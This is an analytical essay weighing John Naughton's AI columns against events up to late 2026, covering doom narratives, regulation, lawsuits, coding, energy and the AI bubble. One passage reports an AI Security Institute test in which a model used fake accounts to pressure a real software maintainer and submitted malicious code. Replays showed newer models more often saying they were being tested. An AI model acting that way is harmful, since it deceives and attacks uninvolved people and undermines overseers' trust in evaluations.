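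Most of the other giants opposed such talk. At the end of 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, the Obsolete Newsletter reviewed technology executives' public statements. Among the nine firms' serving heads, only Elon Musk had said outright that AI might wipe people out. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had compared AI with a microwave oven. In 2014 Zuckerberg had invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, reportedly because lawmakers might conclude that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. Altman is the cynics' best example. In 2015 he described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, but in September 2024, when OpenAI was much richer, he wrote a long post about the future without mentioning extinction. He may have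 used the fear while it was useful, or changed his mind.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) makes a more careful argument, which accepts that the danger could be real. The three pointed out that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do most of what people fear from a rogue machine, and sooner. They thought the greatest risks from technology had always come from people who used it to gather wealth and power, and that the signatories were unusually well placed to do so. Regulation aimed at future rogue systems might strengthen their position further. Naughton had been saying something close to this since 2018, though his version involved a conspiracy. The three also assumed, as they said most signatories did, that runaway AI was "a way off yet", and that assumption looks much shakier after the events of summer 2026.

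Whatever the executives intended, doom stories might still distract people from other worries. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat, a second read about harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

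In the first experiment, the doom stories raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their belief that it could cause immediate harms by 0.18. The only real support for the distraction claim came from the second experiment, in which readers of doom stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi then ran a third, larger experiment with 4,800 Americans, and the drop did not reappear. People in that experiment thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones, whichever stories they had read.

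Warnings of doom may be a poor way to hold people's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. They argued that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public pressure, while concern rose when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health.

But a survey can't settle the whole question, because people can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, while a parliament has limited time. In a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* examines, *Nature*'s editors urged everyone to stop discussing AI doomsday, and they had parliaments and research budgets in mind as well as readers. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, likewise argues that talk of superintelligence diverts policy attention and money from job losses and the concentration of computing power, but he doesn't measure how much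 attention has moved. EU lawmakers, at least, still addressed present harms. The AI Act of 2024 bans some current practices, such as social scoring, and regulates AI used in hiring, credit and policing, with only a small part devoted to large-scale risks from the most powerful models. The distraction claim has failed for public opinion but is still open for governments and research funders.

### Asking for rules and opposing them

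On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that government regulation would be "critical" to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful models. The headline on one of Naughton's columns that month described "tech boys" asking for regulation. The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023) was suspicious of this sudden enthusiasm for rules. The obvious suspicion was that big companies wanted rules that only they could afford to follow.

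California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it exempted almost every small competitor. It required developers of the covered models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

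By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring AI systems to be vetted before release would be "disastrous", according to a summary of the hearing quoted in TheZvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had testified beside him two years earlier, called this an about-face. Marcus's *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025) contrasts it with the day of that earlier testimony, which had felt to him like the highlight of his life.

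The companies then split over regulation. Anthropic endorsed California's next attempt, a milder law passed in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and campaigned against strict state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

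So the firms that warned of extinction in 2023 mostly did not use the warning to obtain the rules that suspicious commentators expected. Once a bill existed, several fought it. That counts against the idea that they used warnings of doom as a ploy to win favourable regulation. But it supports Naughton's broader concern about ownership, since a few companies had enough money to try to choose the legislators who would regulate them.

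### Both dangers in 2026

Anthropic showed how few people might hold that power when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Fortune described the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). A trust whose trustees may not directly hold company stock elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share owned by their holding company. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. It lapses only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

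This is an extraordinary concentration of control, and Naughton is right to worry about who owns the tools. It also contradicts his picture of the corporation as a machine for maximising shareholder value, since outside shareholders will have almost no way to make the company do that. Whether this is better than a company run for its shareholders depends heavily on seven people and some trustees.

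The lawsuits against OpenAI concern the present harms that doom talk was supposed to hide. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026; Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that the eight accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". No court has yet decided the claims, but the attorneys general brought them even though warnings about superintelligence were widespread that year.

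That July, a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, had gone wrong in a way that corporate greed doesn't explain. The institute was running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its safeguards against hacking switched off. The model used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project, as Naughton had noted, and also submitted malicious code to the project. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment that month.

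The institute replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done it. The model attacked no less often when it was told that the target was a real person with no part in the test, although when the researchers asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Bosworth had reasoned similarly about growth, acknowledging the harm but carrying on anyway. But Bosworth's colleagues objected to his memo, and he later said he had never believed it.

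People still made the decisions that allowed this to happen. A company built the model, and a government institute chose the test conditions. But neither wanted the attack, and changing who owned Anthropic would not by itself have prevented it. Naughton's September warning about losing control suggests he had accepted this. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how much better they would behave outside one.

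## ChatGPT as an everyday tool and AI as a bubble

Naughton likened ChatGPT to the spreadsheet in his January 2023 column, *The ChatGPT bot is causing panic now – but it'll soon be as mundane a tool as Excel*. The chatbot had been released weeks earlier, and New York City's schools had just blocked it. He called it "at best" an assistant and said it was here to stay. The word "soon" appears only in the headline, so he set no deadline.

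Naughton was right that ChatGPT would remain in use. The economist Servaas Storm, in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, puts it at more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Storm thinks the investment behind it is a bubble, so he had no motive to overstate its popularity.

In May 2023 Naughton predicted that language models would end up behind text boxes everywhere, and that their spread would be mundane rather than apocalyptic. Events support the first part. Google put a model behind its search box, Microsoft added one to Word, and Meta added one to WhatsApp, so people now come across chatbots while answering messages, even if they never looked for one.

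"Mundane" also describes how most people use these models, so the prediction is partly borne out, but Naughton himself later supplied evidence against it. In his column of 2 November 2026, on the blog page headed *Friday 13 November, 2026*, he reported that the owner of Pinboard, the bookmarking service he relies on for his newsletter, had taken it offline because of two flaws in PHP, the software that assembles many websites' pages on demand. The head of the internet company Cloudflare reported thousands of attempts to exploit one flaw in the ten hours before it was announced, and millions soon afterwards. Naughton blamed language models, which he called "super-competent zombies", but gave no figure for how many of the attacks came from them.

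"At best an assistant" was a fair description of ChatGPT in January 2023, when it invented references and did nothing between messages, but it did not hold as a limit on the technology for even four years. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, such as animation and architectural design, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

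Fable still falls short on most of the projects, and a client who can't tell good work from bad would have to check all of it. But it finished two in five by itself, which no spreadsheet has done.

### Programmers and their employers

In spring 2023 Naughton warned that ChatGPT was making it easier to start programming. This has happened. People with no training now describe the program they want in ordinary English and let a model write it, a practice programmers call "vibe coding".

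Anthropic's engineers also changed how they work, increasingly directing and reviewing the work instead of writing code line by line. Claude wrote over 90% of the code that the company's staff contributed in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

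More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software, because people still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. They doubled the number of changes they proposed, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Some of the gain may have come from cutting the same work into smaller pieces, as people tend to do when a manager sets a numerical target. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not keep pace (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

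Naughton made a similar point in his column of 26 October 2026. He discussed a games developer's obituary for programming alongside Anthropic's account of Scion, a system it had built to keep track of its own code because the standard tool, git, was having trouble handling as many as 30,000 updates in a day. Anthropic built Scion in five months, a job that Naughton reckoned would once have taken four years. He still doubted that programming was dead, because many people can't say clearly what they need and will want someone who can help them work it out.

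The history of the spreadsheet somewhat supports this. In 2015 the American radio programme Planet Money reported that the United States had about 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980, around the time spreadsheets arrived, but about 600,000 more accountants. Once calculation became cheap, clients asked for more of it. The precedent is weaker if the software can also do the teasing out, and a chatbot can already ask a customer questions.

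Organisations have adopted AI more slowly than individuals have. In the drone column he reprinted that September, Naughton (2026) argued that companies must redesign themselves around AI, with new roles and new ways of hiring and buying, as they once did for mainframe computers. Britain's Office for National Statistics found that 23% of businesses were using some form of AI in late September 2025, up from 9% two years before. That is slow compared with the spread of ChatGPT, which has 800 million users, but not slow for British business.

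Spending has since grown much faster. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Events partly support Naughton's claim that take-up has been "relatively slow", but the claim is becoming less true.

### The deal with the devil

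The calm tone of the January column didn't last. A month later, in *ChatGPT isn't a great leap forward*, Naughton (2023) compared the chatbot with Eliza, a program that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum unveiled in 1966. Weizenbaum wanted Eliza's simple script to show that conversation with a computer was bound to be superficial, but people took the program seriously even when they knew how it worked. His secretary reportedly asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

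Naughton thought people were repeating the mistake by finding ChatGPT magical even though they knew it was a "stochastic parrot", a phrase he credited to the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. The comparison with Eliza holds only for the users. Anyone could read Eliza's code and see how it worked, but a language model's code explains very little, because what the model has learned is stored in billions of numbers that nobody wrote.

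Naughton also took from Weizenbaum the idea that people keep making Faustian bargains with computers. They get services that delight them, and if they later decide they gave up too much in return, it will be too late. This idea is too vague for any event to count against it. Naughton has made the bargain himself, since he pays for Claude, and in November 2026 he compared opening it to entering a huge library with a tireless librarian.

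The summary lines of this column and the next were more specific about the harm. The first mentioned ChatGPT's "human and environmental cost". The second, which Naughton copied onto his blog with *Misplaced fears of an 'evil' ChatGPT obscure the real harm being done* (2023), listed "corporate grabs and environmental damage" as the things to worry about. Time magazine had documented the human harm in January 2023, when it reported that an OpenAI contractor paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid them.

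AI has become very cheap to use. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, 750 times less.

One person's chatting also uses little energy. Gilbert (2025), in a Cambridge commentary, noted the widely reported newspaper claim that a message to ChatGPT takes ten times as much electricity as a Google search. That claim assumed about 3 watt-hours a message. In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot takes 0.24 watt-hours, which a three-kilowatt kettle uses in about a third of a second. Willison (2025) quoted the data scientist Hannah Ritchie, who went through the numbers in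 spring 2025 and stopped worrying about her own use.

But an agent that works for hours uses far more energy than a single prompt, and total consumption matters more than the energy used per message. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's total, and expected that to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI. Gilbert wanted companies to disclose the resources used to develop their models, which an individual user can neither see nor reduce. Naughton's worry about the environment holds for the industry as a whole, but it was a poor reason for anyone to feel guilty about asking ChatGPT a question.

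### The election that AI was supposed to swing

On 29 April 2024 Naughton (2024) posted a forecast by Scott Galloway, who teaches marketing at New York University, under the heading "The real threat…". Galloway expected that year's American election to be "the World Cup of online disinformation", with fake recordings of candidates and bots that could argue with millions of people at once. Naughton's heading suggests that he agreed with Galloway's main point, that the danger lies in what people do with AI, but the election forecast was Galloway's.

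In January 2024 a political consultant sent New Hampshire Democrats a phone message in a cloned version of Joe Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the primary. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* reviewed known cases from that year's elections around the world. About half were not meant to deceive voters. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI newsreaders to protect themselves from the government. Most of the deceptive fakes would have been cheap to make without AI. According to the essay, getting a lie in front of people has always been harder than making one, and AI doesn't make distribution much cheaper.

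Romania's experience fits this explanation because the problem there was mostly how content was distributed. In December 2024, its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence files described a coordinated TikTok campaign for a little-known candidate.

The known cases leave out any fakes that nobody caught, but no study has shown that AI swung a major election in 2024, so the forecast failed for that year. Later elections may go differently. After 2024, the Munich Security Conference warned against complacency, partly because AI tools were becoming more persuasive, and they have since become more so. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Covert persuasion looks much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion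 has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports that two months of a chatbot quietly arguing against people's views shifted those views by the equivalent of one percentage point.

### Five stages of a bubble

Naughton made his fullest case against the boom in April 2024, in *From boom to burst, the AI bubble is only heading in one direction*. An investment bubble is a rise in asset prices that expected profits do not justify and that ends in a sharp fall. The column divided bubbles into five stages, following a scheme that goes back to the American economist Hyman Minsky. First, investors come to believe that something new will change the future (*displacement*). Money then pours in (*boom*), and people stop asking whether prices make sense (*euphoria*). Some investors start to sell (*profit-taking*), and finally everyone tries to sell at once (*panic*).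 Naughton placed AI in the euphoria stage.

A few weeks later he posted a Financial Times chart comparing the chipmaker Nvidia with Cisco, whose equipment internet companies rushed to buy in the 1990s. "We're in a bubble", he wrote, adding that nobody seemed to acknowledge it. But Galloway said so that same month in *Bubble AI*, and thought the only interesting questions were when it would pop and who would survive. By October 2025 the warning was common. In *AI's double bubble trouble*, Thornhill (2025) listed the IMF, the Bank of England, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Citi among those who thought share prices had risen too far.

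Anyone who sold Nvidia shares in April 2024 missed a large gain. The company was worth about $2.2 trillion when Naughton wrote. By late 2025 it was worth nearly $5 trillion, according to Telecomlive's *AI bubble is real and it will birth giants*. New Statesman (2024) calculated that £100 invested in Nvidia in the week of ChatGPT's launch would have made a profit of about £700 by September 2024.

Carrigan (2024), in *When will the AI bubble burst?*, quoted an account of investors stampeding out of American technology shares on 2 August 2024. In January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much it could do with fewer chips. The shares recovered both times. If AI was in Minsky's euphoria stage in April 2024, that stage lasted at least another year and a half. Minsky's scheme doesn't give the length of any stage, so the claim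 that AI had reached euphoria is too vague to test.

### More data and more computing power

Naughton called the industry's faith in more data and computing power a fantasy, and within months he had some support. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that training on ever more text would end because there is only one internet. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, was only modestly better than its predecessor at many tasks.

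By then developers had found another use for computing power. OpenAI had used trial and error to train o1, released in September 2024, to work through a problem in writing before answering. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad team, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt at each problem, while the older GPT-4o averaged 12%. OpenAI found that the scores kept rising with more of this training and more time to think, both of which take computing power. DeepSeek then published a similar method. One of its models rose from about 16% to 71% on the same exam through trial and error, with no human-written solutions to copy.

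The advances in mathematics and physics in 2026 came after two more years of this work. As a forecast that more computing power would stop producing advances, Naughton's claim was therefore wrong. It is still an open question whether any amount of computing power will lead to AGI.

Naughton returned to the limits of data in his column of 9 November 2026. He described a *Nature* paper in which researchers trained a language model on text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Naughton feared that the whole industry was heading for the same result as human writing ran out, unless somebody solved the problem.

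The experiment is sound, but developers don't have to train models that way. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) found that models did not collapse when new machine-written text was added to the human text instead of replacing it. The *Nature* experiment also didn't check the machine-written text for correctness. Developers can do this in mathematics and programming, and train only on the correct answers, but it is harder for an essay on church architecture.

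### Who makes money

In April 2024 Naughton wrote that only the hardware makers were profiting from AI. That was broadly right, and it is still mostly right. OpenAI did not expect a profit until 2030, according to Telecomlive. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing. (Its net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge.)

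Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, so Anthropic may be able to afford this, but quarter-on-quarter growth had already slowed to 47%, from 144% a quarter earlier. A small error in forecasting that growth would greatly change the estimate of what Anthropic can pay.

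Much of the industry's money now circulates among the same companies. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, own stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing power. When investors value Anthropic more highly, both can book the paper gain as income, which makes their own shares look cheaper relative to earnings. If the valuation fell, they would book losses and their shares would look more expensive.

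In late November 2026 the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank also thought some share prices still looked "stretched", despite recent falls. Borrowing makes a crash more dangerous because the losses reach lenders who never meant to bet on AI. This is good evidence that Naughton was worrying about something real, though it doesn't show that prices will collapse.

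### Why "it will burst" is hard to get wrong

Naughton concluded that "it will burst". Bubbles burst by definition, so this only adds confidence to the claim that AI is a bubble. The prediction also has no date, so if prices rise for ten more years, he can say that the panic is still to come, and nearly every market falls sharply sooner or later. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has an obvious interest in the matter, but his logic was sound when he complained to his staff that critics took a bad quarter as proof of a bubble and a good one as fuel for it.

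Naughton's forecast is too vague to test as he wrote it, and even a crash might not vindicate him. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, who ran the US central bank, publicly asked whether "irrational exuberance" had inflated share prices. The crash began more than three years later, and when the S&P 500 index reached its lowest point in October 2002, it was still slightly higher than on the day he spoke. A fairer test of Naughton's forecast would be whether AI shares fall below their April 2024 level and stay there for some years. Nvidia would have to lose more than half its late-2025 value just to return to that level.

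A crash would not mean that AI had never amounted to much. Cisco's shares lost almost nine-tenths of their value after March 2000 and took until December 2025 to regain their old peak, while the internet went on to reach most of the world. The economist Carlota Perez thinks this is the usual pattern. In her theory, which Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* applies to AI, speculators overpay for railways or cables and lose their money in the crash, but everyone else then uses what was built. AI may leave less behind, because chips go out of date in a few years and a railway cutting lasts for generations. Power stations and grid connections would last longer than the chips.

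Shares can also fall because the technology works. In February 2026 software companies' shares crashed as investors worried about what AI would do to those companies' business. Evans (2026) noted that investors were afraid at the same time that the big four technology platforms would never earn back the $650 billion they planned to spend.

Pairing warnings of a bubble with scepticism about AI doom is still popular. In *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* (October 2026), Roger McNamee dismissed the idea that rogue machines might kill us and warned of a financial crash instead. McNamee was an early investor in Google and Facebook, so his view of the finances deserves attention. But investors can overvalue an AI company whether its machines are dangerous or useless. Competition could bankrupt a company by driving down its prices, and its models would then be cheaper for everyone, including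 people who want to misuse them.
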